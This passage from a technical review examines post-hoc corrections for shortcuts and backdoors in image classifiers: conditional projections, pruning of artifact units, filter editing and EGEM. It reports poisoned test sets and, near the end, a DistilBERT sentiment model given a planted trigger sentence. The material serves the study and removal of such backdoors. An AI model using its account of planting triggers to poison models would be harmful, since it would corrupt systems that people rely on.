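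The F1 scores confirm this. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of that class that are right) and recall (the share of its members that the network finds), and the table gives the average over the classes. A constant answer of "class 0" has an F1 of 57.3% for class 0 and zero for class 1, which averages to the reported 28.6%. VGG16's accuracy of 59.9% and F1 of 37.5% likewise match a constant answer of "class 1".

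The projection did even more damage in the shortcut version, where it removed ten directions at once. ResNet18's scores match those of a model that always answers "class 0", and EfficientNet-B0's match those of a model that always answers some other class. VGG16 did barely better than a model that always gives the same answer.

With reactive projection under the artifact condition, ResNet18 scores 97.6% on clean birds and 97.0% on birds with a green box, by far the best result in the backdoor test. But the constant projection made this network predict class 0 for every bird, and the reactive version applies the same projection to the images it flags. Simply assigning class 0 to every image with a green box would therefore do equally well. The test can't show whether the corrected head still recognises birds, because no bird of class 1 had a green box.

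In four of the six combinations of network and dataset, the class condition gives exactly the same accuracies as no correction. In three of those four, the constant projection had pushed all or nearly all images into the class that triggers the condition, so projecting only the images already in that class changes nothing. Clean accuracy is intact because the correction did not change the predictions, even though VGG16's artifact relevance on the backdoor fell from 22.7% to 11.3%.

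The class condition does not help if the projection harms clean members of the listed class. In the backdoored ResNet18, the projection ran on every clean bird that the network had assigned to class 1 and changed the prediction to class 0, so clean accuracy was 40.1%, the same as with the constant projection. In EfficientNet-B0 on the shortcut version, clean accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, or about 30 birds. But judging from the percentages, only 34 clean birds belonged to class 0, so the network had apparently stopped recognising almost the whole class.

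### Results on ISIC 2019

For the skin photographs, the researchers suppressed band-aids, skin markers and reflections. They tested on ordinary images and on a poisoned test set with a reflection pasted onto every image. All values are percentages.

| Network | Correction | Clean accuracy | Clean F1 | Poisoned accuracy | Poisoned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 83.3 | 79.4 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
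| | Constant | 61.0 | 21.5 | 45.1 | 14.4 |
| | If class | 83.3 | 79.1 | 59.5 | 52.4 |
| | If artifact | 83.0 | 79.0 | 46.2 | 43.8 |
| | If both | 83.0 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| VGG16 | None | 79.5 | 73.2 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| | Constant | 63.8 | 30.9 | 56.8 | 24.3 |
| | If class | 78.2 | 72.4 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| | If artifact | 79.2 | 72.4 | 27.6 | 15.4 |
| | If both | 79.2 | 73.0 | 27.4 | 20.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 85.3 | 82.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
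| | Constant | 51.5 | 8.5 | 51.7 | 8.5 |
| | If class | 78.6 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| | If artifact | 83.5 | 79.8 | 59.8 | 45.1 |
| | If both | 84.4 | 81.2 | 63.0 | 56.3 |

On clean images, the constant projection lowers accuracy by 15.7 to 33.8 points, while R-ClArC with both conditions lowers it by at most 0.9. After the constant projection, EfficientNet-B0's scores match those of a network that predicts "mole" for every image, which is correct for about half of them.

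Accuracy on the poisoned test set shows how much of the shortcut remains. The class condition raises it by 9.4 points for ResNet18, 27.6 for VGG16 and 7.8 for EfficientNet-B0, but all three networks remain 20 to 32 points below their original clean accuracy. Adding the artifact condition removes much of that improvement, and nearly all of it in ResNet18.

VGG16 is the only network on which the constant projection has the highest accuracy on poisoned images, at 56.8%, compared with 27.4% to 47.7% for the reactive versions. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to missed detections. VGG16's reflection detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but its data could contain five clean images for every reflection. At that ratio, a detector that missed 40% of the reflections and had no false alarms would still be 93% accurate. The detectors were also trained on natural reflections, so they may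 miss pasted ones. Another possible reason is that the constant projection removes all three artifacts, whereas the artifact condition removes only those it detects.

The 56.8% accuracy is only about five points above the 51.7% that answering "mole" for every poisoned image would score. The class condition also has a higher F1 than the constant projection, 32.1% against 24.3%. By accuracy alone, the choice for VGG16 depends on how many images across all classes have a reflection. The constant projection is more accurate than the version with both conditions if more than about 34% do, and more accurate than the class condition if more than about 61% do.

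Results on images with naturally occurring artifacts show that applying the projection conditionally doesn't make the projection itself any safer. EfficientNet-B0 classified 83.9% of these images correctly before the correction and 60.7% with the artifact condition. Some of this loss could come from removing a shortcut that gave the right answers, but the constant projection has the same accuracy and the same F1 score (18.9%), and both scores match those of a network that answers "mole" for every image. Such a network would still call a melanoma with a band-aid a mole, but now because of the correction. The other two networks lost no accuracy under the reactive versions, and VGG16 improved from 78.6% to as much as 83.9%. However, the percentages fit a sample of only 56 images, so this improvement amounts to three images.

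### Conditional corrections from 2025 and 2026

Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison included the constant projection but not R-ClArC. Other recent work has made the edit more specific to each image or tried to make the condition unnecessary.

R-ClArC gives every flagged image the same clean value along the artifact's direction. Evidence Reset (Wang and Lu, 2026, *Inference Dynamics*) instead estimates what each image's activations would have been without the artifact. It uses a mask of the artifact's location to blank out the activations there, then reconstructs them from the surrounding activations. A small trained selector selects the layer at which to do this, or leaves the image unchanged. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the selector and the reconstruction module must be trained on pairs of images with and without the artifact.

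The method was tested on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts for the car type. The results are percentages, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Correction | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 75.8 | 94.7 | 47.7 |
| Artifact removed from the image | 94.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 63.8 |
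| Reset at the best fixed layer | 96.0 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 73.9 |
| Reset at a layer chosen per image | 96.3 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 77.3 |

Choosing the layer separately for each image adds 2.4 and 3.4 points to worst-group accuracy. The option to do nothing matters mainly for images where the shortcut agrees with the label. Without it, accuracy on these images falls from 96.9% to 95.3%, averaged over both datasets, while worst-group accuracy falls only from 85.6% to 85.1%. These results can't be compared directly with R-ClArC's, because the datasets differ and Evidence Reset needs training and a mask for every test image.

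The correction can also vary in strength. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes dampening a unit strongly when its value is typical only of the unwanted concept, and weakly when other concepts also produce that value. This would suit the reflection direction in ISIC 2019, because pale skin also scores high along it.

*GAPS* (2026) makes a similar decision for each unit in language models, at every step of text generation. It edits only units that reliably distinguish the unwanted concept from the desired one, and only when their current value fits the unwanted concept better. In the language model Gemma-3, this reduced toxic output from 6.52% to 0.48% with the same loss of other abilities. Most of the gain came from choosing when to edit a unit rather than which units to edit. The rule assumes that both concepts are equally likely beforehand, which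 would cause many false alarms for a rare artifact. If 1% of images contain a band-aid, an activation indicates that a band-aid is more likely present than absent only if it is more than 99 times as likely with a band-aid as without one.

Some edits have a built-in condition. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, describe activations as sums of concept vectors with non-negative coefficients. They subtract the spurious concepts' contributions from every image's activations and rescale the result to its original length. The edit leaves an image unchanged if its coefficients for those concepts are all zero, so it needs no separate detector. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% and overall accuracy from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. Suppressing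 the same number of randomly chosen concepts gave worst-group accuracies of 43.7% on Waterbirds and 45.4% on CelebA, so the gains depended on which concepts were suppressed.

A better direction can also reduce the need for a condition. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the CAVs of different concepts more nearly orthogonal before projecting. One test used CelebA portraits with a timestamp printed on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. P-ClArC with an ordinary CAV helped slightly on stamped images but clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the orthogonalised CAV, the timestamp affected the network less, and accuracy on clean images fell less. Orthogonalising reduces overlap between directions, but it can't help where the same feature is a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another, as stripes are for horses and zebras.

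For such cases, one can build the condition into the classifier's training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise a classifier for relying on one concept only in images where another is active. They trained a new output layer on a frozen image model to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue if it was visible and otherwise by the ears. Heatmaps showed the classifier following this rule, and masking parts of the images confirmed it. However, the paper demonstrates this on only one breed of dog and gives no accuracy figures for a shortcut.

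## Finding and zeroing the units that carry the artifact

A projection along a CAV usually changes every unit in the layer a little. Pruning changes only a few units but deletes everything in them. It requires a list of units rather than a direction, and the usual way to find that list is by trial:

1. Choose a layer and score each unit by how strongly it responds to the artifact.
2. Rank the units by score.
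3. Set the highest-ranked unit to zero, or to its mean on clean images.
4. Measure accuracy on clean images, class by class, and on a poisoned test set.
5. Move on to the next unit. Stop when poisoned accuracy has levelled off, or when clean accuracy has fallen further than one is willing to accept.

Pruning shouldn't stop just because zeroing one unit has no effect. If seven units detect the same watermark, the shortcut may keep working until most of them are zeroed. The stopping point should be chosen on different images from those used to report the result, because the best of many stopping points will look good partly by luck.

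### Three ways to score a unit

Network dissection compares where a unit responds with where a concept appears. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They enlarged each unit's activation map to the size of the image and counted the unit as active wherever its value was in the top 1% of all its values, across all images and positions. A segmentation model marked the pixels that showed the concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

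```
IoU =  share of positions where the unit is active AND the concept is present
       ----------------------------------------------------------------------
       share of positions where the unit is active OR the concept is present
```

Each unit received the label of the concept it matched best, out of 1,825. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and some concepts matched several units. A useful detector can still have a low intersection over union (IoU). Unit 150 had an IoU of only 9.0% for airplanes, but a threshold on its peak activation separated ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

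Scores for a rare artifact would be lower still. About 0.7% of the photographs in ISIC 2019 show a band-aid. If the band-aid fills 15% of each photograph, band-aids occupy 0.11% of all positions. Each unit is active at 1% of positions by definition, so none could score above about 11%. Using images with more band-aids raises this limit. Dissection also needs a mask of the artifact, but anyone who pastes the artifact into clean images already has one.

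The second kind of score measures how well a unit's activation, regardless of location, separates images with the artifact from images without it. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) used it to look for units that detect Chinese watermarks, a known shortcut for the ImageNet class "carton". They took 998 ImageNet images and made a copy of each with seven random Chinese characters at a random place. For each unit they computed the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random watermarked image activates the unit more than a random clean one. They ranked units by the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, because an AUC near 0 means that the watermark switches the unit off, which is as informative as an AUC near 1.

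They also scored the class outputs of 20 networks in this way. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive. Across the networks, the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". A shortcut that seems to belong to one class can therefore influence many others.

As with CAVs, the AUC would be misleading if many of the band-aid images also contained moles, because a unit that responds to moles could score well. Pasting band-aids onto copies of band-aid-free images avoids this. Dissection is less prone to the problem because it checks where a unit is active, and a unit that responds to the mole is active outside the band-aid.

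### Searching for an unknown artifact with DORA

Dissection and the AUC both require that someone already knows what the artifact is. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, proposed a way to find suspicious units without any data. It assumes that an artifact has little in common with what the rest of the layer detects, so its units should stand out:

1. For each unit, start from random noise and adjust the image by gradient ascent until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Make several such images.
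2. Run them through the network and record the mean activation of every unit in the layer. This gives a list of numbers, *r*ᵢ, for unit *i*.
3. Compute the distance between every two units from the angle between their lists:

```
distance(i, j) = √(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / √2
```

4. Give the distances to an outlier detector. The researchers used the local outlier factor, which looks for points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours.

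They first tested this on a case with a known answer. They trained a ResNet18 on 200 classes of natural images and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether the outputs for the digit classes stood out. With the version of the distance given above, the local outlier factor separated the digit outputs from the natural-image outputs with an AUC of 0.87.

They then applied DORA to the 512 units of the pooling layer in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with five images per unit, and flagged the top 1% as outliers. The paper reports five outliers but lists six: units 7, 99, 154, 160, 162 and 393. The synthetic images for unit 154 contained patterns like Chinese characters. When the researchers tested the layer on real images with and without Chinese watermarks, unit 154 had the highest AUC, 0.94. Its nearest neighbours (units 129, 347, 489, 81, 439 and 282) also responded to the watermarks.

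None of those six neighbours is on the list of outliers. Pruning only the flagged units would have removed one of the seven units in the group, so it makes sense to score an outlier's neighbours as well. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss an artifact that affects many units, because those units are then no longer unusual.

Outlier units can also be harmless. In a ResNet50 from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the researchers flagged six units. One responded to white backgrounds, but the other five seemed to detect rare, natural concepts. Someone still has to look at the images and use a second score to confirm that a flagged unit carries an artifact.

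Bykov and colleagues tested only detection. They did not remove unit 154 or any other unit, so their results do not show how well the network would work without it.

### Zeroing a unit is a projection

Removing unit *i* is a special case of P-ClArC in which *v* is the axis of that unit. Then *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) is just *a*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ, and the formula becomes

```
h(a) = a − v (aᵢ − zᵢ)
```

This replaces *a*ᵢ with *z*ᵢ and leaves every other unit unchanged. The edit is P-ClArC with the unit's axis as the CAV if *z*ᵢ is the unit's mean on clean images, and ordinary pruning if *z*ᵢ is zero. The units' axes are orthogonal, unlike most CAVs, so removing several units one after another gives the same result as removing them together.

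The clean mean was suggested because the head may never receive a zero, but setting units to their means can do more damage than zeroing them. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the difference was significant when growing numbers of units were removed from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that the units came after a ReLU, so many of them are zero on most images, whereas few images may produce the mean.

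Setting a unit to zero has nearly the same effect as setting it to its clean mean if the unit is active only when the artifact is present, because its clean mean is close to zero. The difference is large for a unit that the artifact switches off. Zeroing that unit gives every image the value typical of a watermarked one, a mistake P-ClArC avoids by using the clean mean.

### An artifact spread over many units

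Pruning works well if the artifact's direction lies close to a few axes. If *v* has length one, the length that remains after removing a set of units is

```
√(1 − sum of vᵢ² over the removed units)
```

Suppose the artifact is spread evenly over 100 units, so *v* has 100 entries of 0.1. Zeroing 10 of these units leaves √0.9, or about 95%, of the length of *v*. The last column of the table shows how much of the artifact's effect on a class score remains if the head is linear and gives all 100 units the same weight.

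| Units zeroed | Length left | Effect on the score left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 50 | 71% | 50% |
| 90 | 32% | 10% |
| 99 | 10% | 1% |

Projecting out *v* would remove the whole effect by removing one dimension, whereas pruning has to remove all 100 units, along with everything else they represent. If a single entry of *v* were 0.95 instead, zeroing that one unit would leave only 31% of the length. Anyone with a pattern CAV can therefore check in advance whether pruning is promising by squaring its entries and counting how many of the largest squares it takes to reach, say, 99% of their sum.

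An evenly spread artifact is also hard to find by scoring units. If it moves the activation by five standard deviations along *v* and the noise in each unit is independent, each of the 100 units moves by only half a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of 0.64. No single unit looks like a watermark detector, although the component along *v* has an AUC above 0.999.

But pruning can remove more of the artifact than projecting out a single direction. A band-aid's shift varies from image to image, so projecting out the average direction removes only part of it. If all these shifts are confined to the same ten units, holding those units at a fixed value removes every shift.

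Whether trained networks keep artifacts in separate units is an open question. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports experiments in which a two-layer network formed one subnetwork for the shortcut and another for the legitimate feature, and kept the shortcut after learning the legitimate feature. Pruning would be ideal for such a network. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) analyse deeper networks in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, but they assume that the two subnetworks exist. If the units mix features, one can look for a basis that separates the features better, such as sparse features.

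### How much depends on a single unit

A unit may detect the artifact without having much influence on the network's answers. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They scored a unit's selectivity by taking its mean activation on the class that activates it most, subtracting its mean on all other classes, and dividing by the sum of the two means. Then they zeroed units and measured the loss on test images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and this loss was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, but this came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

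The paper concludes that studying highly selective units may be misleading. This conclusion may not apply to artifacts, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as a watermark, and they say their results may not carry over.

Their measure of damage also covered all classes at once. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the damage to each class separately. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Selectivity predicted this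 worst-case damage quite well, but it didn't predict the overall damage.

Bau and colleagues obtained similar results in their scene classifier by zeroing units without retraining. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects of removal on other images. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept only the top 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%.

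This is encouraging for pruning, because it shows that a few units can carry most of the evidence for a class. But overall accuracy can hide the damage from pruning. With 365 equally common classes, a network that stops recognising one of them loses at most 0.27 points, which would be easy to miss. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a concept tend to be important for many classes, so even a unit that cleanly detects the watermark may also help the network recognise other classes.

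Removing one unit at a time can make a unit look less important than it is, because other units can carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that single-unit removal may explain why studies of selectivity conflict. The timing of removal also matters. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units does more damage early in training than later.

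### Pruning shortcut units without retraining

The most recent test on a standard shortcut dataset gives pruning little support. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and zeroed the one, two or three channels with the largest weights or loss gradients. Training accuracy on the two rare combinations of bird and background mostly fell, with changes of up to 11.96 points, while accuracy on the common combinations changed by no more than 2.15 points. Test accuracy stayed about the same.

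You et al. take this as evidence that a few channels memorise the rare training images. But the network classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly in training, which suggests little memorisation. A group with so many errors probably has many borderline images, so disturbing any important channel might affect it more than a group with 97% accuracy. Either way, removing these channels did not correct the shortcut. Large weights and gradients show that a channel matters, but not that it carries the background.

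Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, had much better results by scoring filters according to what happens when they are missing. Their method works as follows:

1. Zero a random subset of the network's convolutional filters, such as 5% of them, and record the margin for each image, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Repeat this many thousands of times.
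2. For each image, fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which filters were present. The coefficient of a filter estimates how much it helps or hurts on that image.
3. Compare each filter's coefficients on the images to be corrected with its coefficients on a reference set, using a *t*-statistic.
4. Zero the filters that hurt the first set most relative to the second.

Because the method removes many filters at once, it can partly account for redundancy among them. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, its predictions for new random subsets had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes in margin, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing each filter separately. However, the method needs a lot of computation, and that experiment used 100,000 random subsets.

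The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the edit. None of the networks had any further training.

| Task and shortcut | Filters zeroed | Accuracy on affected images | Accuracy on other or all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 210 of 22,720 | 64 → 83 (worst group) | 87, no loss on average |
| CelebA, sex for blond hair | 26 of 22,720 | 47 → 85 (worst group) | 96 → about 91 |
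| CIFAR-10, blue square on airplanes | 25 of 2,306 | 37 → 84 | 89, changed by at most 1 |

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the edit needed only 20 labelled training images from each group. But the method selects filters by their effect on accuracy, so the filters it selects may not respond to the artifact. The worst group in CelebA is usually blond men, who are rare in the dataset. An edit that made the network predict "blond" more often would also raise accuracy on that group and lower it on the much larger groups without blond hair, which is the pattern in the table. The Waterbirds result is harder to explain this way because average accuracy didn't fall.

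The blue square that Shah and colleagues present as a backdoor is closer to a true shortcut, because they put it on half of the airplane images in the training set, apparently without relabelling anything. They chose which filters to zero using just ten pairs of images with and without the square, and zeroing them raised the correlation between the network's outputs on such pairs from 0.41 to 0.92. This is the clearest success for hard pruning, but the case was favourable. A planted square looks the same in every image, so a few filters may be enough to detect it. There is less reason to expect a few filters to be enough for band-aids or collars.

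They also tested an artifact that varies more. CLIP can mistake a household object for a taxi if it has a label with the word "taxi" on it. The researchers used images with digitally added text to select which rows of a CLIP vision transformer's weight matrices to remove, since the model has no convolutional filters of this kind. Accuracy on such images rose from 51% to 89%. On photographs of objects with real labels, it rose from 54% to 86%, so an edit based on digitally added artifacts can carry over to real ones.

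*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) looks for an even smaller edit, the single-weight change that most reduces the loss on the worst group. Zeroing a unit cuts it off from every class, whereas changing one weight in the last layer affects only how one class uses the unit. The narrower edit could help when the same feature is a shortcut for one class and valid evidence for another. However, changing a single weight can't correct a shortcut that reaches the class score through many units. Soft pruning, which scales units down instead of removing them, is another gentler option.

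### Pruning followed by retraining

Retraining alone may leave an artifact's units intact. In *DORA*, Bykov and colleagues took a DenseNet121 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned all its weights on chest X-rays. A unit that detected Latin text had an AUC of 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 afterwards.

You et al. combined pruning with fine-tuning. At the start of each training round, they copied the network and removed the top 0.01% of the copy's channels, which is about two channels in a ResNet-50. They then trained the full network to classify the images and to produce features similar to those of the pruned copy. This raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. For a vision transformer, the gains were 23.8 and 9.5 points. Zeroing the channels alone had not helped, so the improvement comes from using the pruned copy to guide training. Some of it comes from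 the choice of loss, because squared error worked better than the usual cross-entropy.

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues took a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet and ranked the units before the last layer by how well they detected Chinese watermarks. They left out the highest-ranked units and trained only a new last layer on the rest, to recognise the 256 categories of Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs. Leaving out 0.5% of the units, or about 11, considerably reduced the new class outputs' response to watermarks. They could leave out up to 10% without a significant loss of accuracy.

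That is little damage for removing some 220 units, but training the new layer could compensate by putting more weight on other units. The same removal could do more damage with a frozen head. The task was also easier than correcting the original classifier, because the new layer was trained on a different dataset. Watermarks presumably don't predict the label there, so training would not have favored detecting them from the remaining units. A last layer retrained on ImageNet, where watermarks still appear on cartons, could learn to combine many weak traces of them into a new detector.

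## Shrinking what clean data never uses

Nearly all the corrections so far need examples of the artifact, or at least images the network misclassifies because of the shortcut. Someone who downloads a trained classifier may have neither. Suppose its makers trained it on horse pictures with a copyright tag in the corner, and the user has a few hundred untagged photographs of horses and cats. The network may still classify a cat with a copyright tag as a horse. But it classifies all the user's photographs correctly and its heatmaps fall on the animals, so the user sees no sign of a shortcut and can't estimate its direction.

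*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) proposes Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM) for cases where the shortcut is unknown. EGEM keeps the parts of the network that contribute to its predictions on clean images and weakens the rest. This works if the shortcut depends on parts that contribute little to those predictions.

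### From explanations to a scaling factor

In layer-wise relevance propagation and similar attribution methods, the contribution to a class score that passes from unit *i* of the chosen layer to unit *j* of the next layer has the form

```
R = aᵢ w dⱼ
```

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *w* is the weight between the two units, and *d*ⱼ measures how strongly the score depends on unit *j*. The network's sensitivity to unit *i* along this path is *w* *d*ⱼ, the same product without the activation. A watermark detector that stays at zero on every clean image contributes nothing to any heatmap, however large its weight. That is why clean heatmaps can't reveal the shortcut.

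EGEM looks for a new weight that leaves the contributions on clean images almost unchanged and makes the sensitivity as small as possible:

```
minimise  E[ (aᵢ w dⱼ − aᵢ w_old dⱼ)²  +  λ (w dⱼ)² ]
```

E stands for the mean over the clean images, and λ sets how heavily sensitivity counts. Each weight appears only in its own term, so one can solve for it separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

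```
w = w_old · E[aᵢ² dⱼ²] / (E[aᵢ² dⱼ²] + λ E[dⱼ²])
```

If *a*ᵢ² and *d*ⱼ² are uncorrelated over the clean images, *d*ⱼ cancels, and every weight leaving unit *i* shrinks by the same factor:

```
cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ)
```

One can therefore leave the weights unchanged and multiply the unit's activation by *c*ᵢ. In a convolutional layer, the same factor multiplies a channel's values at every position.

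Despite its name, the method uses explanation heatmaps only to decide which images count as approved, and they do not appear in the final formula. In their main experiments, Linhardt and colleagues skipped the heatmap check and treated every correctly classified clean image as approved.

### An example with two units

Take one unit that is active on clean images and one that is nearly silent.

| Unit | E[*a*²] | Factor at λ = 0.1 | Factor at λ = 1 |
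|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Nearly silent | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If a copyright tag raises the silent unit by 5, the input to the head rises by about 0.45 at λ = 0.1 and 0.05 at λ = 1. The larger λ removes more of the shortcut but also cuts the active unit's signal by a fifth.

EGEM can only reduce the sensitivity of each unit, but it can make the class score more sensitive to an object. This contradicts Linhardt and colleagues' claim that EGEM can only reduce a network's sensitivity, which would rule out new shortcuts. Suppose the head subtracts the silent unit from the active one, and some object raises both by 1, so that it has no effect on the score. After scaling at λ = 0.1, the object raises the score by 0.98 − 0.09 = 0.89, because EGEM has weakened the silent unit much more than the active one.

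EGEM also barely shrinks a unit that has the value 2 on every clean image, because the unit's mean square is 4. An artifact that switches this unit off therefore keeps nearly its full effect.

### When units are shared

The scaling factor can separate the shortcut from legitimate features only if they use different units. PCA-EGEM relaxes this condition by first changing the coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions *u*ₖ and ranks them by how much the clean activations vary along them. PCA-EGEM then shrinks the components along these directions instead of the units:

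```
h(a) = a − sum over k of (1 − cₖ) uₖ uₖᵀ(a − ā)
cₖ = variance along uₖ / (variance along uₖ + λ)
```

Here *ā* is the mean clean activation. A direction with *c*ₖ = 0 gets exactly the P-ClArC edit, with the clean mean as the reference value, and other directions get a weaker version of it. The formula also handles the constant unit because it measures distance from the mean. That unit has zero variance on clean data, so PCA-EGEM fixes its activation at 2 and the artifact can't switch it off.

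For example, suppose that two units have a mean of zero and rise and fall together on clean images, with a variance of 4 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1). Each unit then has a variance of about 2, so at λ = 0.1 plain EGEM multiplies both by 0.95. If the artifact moves activations along (1, −1), plain EGEM leaves 95% of that shift, while PCA-EGEM leaves 9%. But if the artifact moves only the first unit, half of the shift's squared length lies along (1, 1), which PCA-EGEM preserves, and 69% of the shift's length remains.

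Linhardt and colleagues compared the two versions on handwritten digits with four different shortcuts. Plain EGEM worked when the shortcut was a few added pixels. It reduced accuracy when the shortcut was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower part of the digit, whereas PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high for all four. They suggest that plain EGEM may have handled the added pixels better because these had the most concentrated effect on the activations. They measured concentration by dividing the Euclidean length of the change in activations by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which gives 1 if only one unit changes and 0.1 if 100 units change equally.

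### Tests on hidden shortcuts

For the main experiments, the researchers took networks with known shortcuts and kept all artifact samples out of the data used for the correction.

| Task | Artifact | Share of its class with the artifact | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | three pixels in a corner of the digit 8 | 70% | small convolutional network |
| ISIC 2019, eight diagnoses | coloured patch beside a mole | 1.5% | VGG-16 |
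| ImageNet, carton against crate, envelope or packet | watermark and web address on cartons | 43.8% | ResNet50 |
| ImageNet, mountain bike against tandem | grey frame around mountain bikes | 2.8% | VGG-16 |

The carton row covers three separate tasks. The ImageNet networks were standard downloads, so their shortcuts had arisen without anyone planting them.

Each correction used 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images where a class had too few. The researchers measured accuracy on a clean test set and on a fully poisoned version of it. They compared EGEM with ridge refitting, which fits a new last layer to the clean images' labels, and with retraining, which fine-tunes every layer on those images.

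Another baseline refits the last layer to reproduce the original network's outputs while penalising large weights. Apart from the centring, its solution scales the weights along each principal direction by the same kind of factor as PCA-EGEM. Comparing the two therefore mostly tests whether it helps to edit earlier layers too.

On the digits, the original network lost about 30% of its clean accuracy when every image had the artifact. After each of the corrections, clean and poisoned accuracy were both within 4% of the original clean accuracy. EGEM and PCA-EGEM had almost the same accuracy on clean and poisoned digits, but lost slightly more accuracy on clean digits than the alternatives.

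The methods differed more clearly on ISIC 2019. Only PCA-EGEM raised poisoned accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and it did not lose clean accuracy. With every method, a gap remained between accuracy on clean and poisoned images. Retraining improved clean accuracy but left poisoned accuracy virtually unchanged. This would be expected if the patch has its own units, because a unit that outputs zero on clean images gives no gradient to its outgoing weights, so training on those images does not change them.

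Knowing the artifact doesn't guarantee a better result. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that in another skin-lesion network, zeroing 40 units (out of 512) linked to plasters, rulers and red skin only slightly reduced sensitivity to these artifacts.

PCA-EGEM was also the most robust method on two of the three carton tasks. Retraining had the highest accuracy on the carton-versus-envelope task, on both clean and poisoned images. No method improved poisoned accuracy on the mountain-bike task, where the frame already had little effect and the corrections did more harm than good. The ImageNet tasks had only 100 test images each, plus mirrored copies, so small differences between methods mean little.

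The largest recovery in accuracy was on text. Linhardt and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and added a sentence about "my unrefined opinion" to the end of a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA-EGEM, using 2,000 reviews without the sentence, raised accuracy on these altered reviews to 88.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 90.1%. The shortcut was unusual because it depended on the word "unrefined", which the model splits into fragments including "fine". No shortcut developed when the researchers left that word out.

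### Choosing the strength with a slack rule

The best value of λ depends on how much of the shortcut survives, which the user can't measure without artifact samples. Linhardt and colleagues instead use the strongest correction that clean accuracy can bear:

1. Set aside some clean images for validation.
2. Apply the correction at increasing strengths.
3. Keep the strongest version whose validation accuracy is at most *s*% below the original network's. They call *s* the slack.

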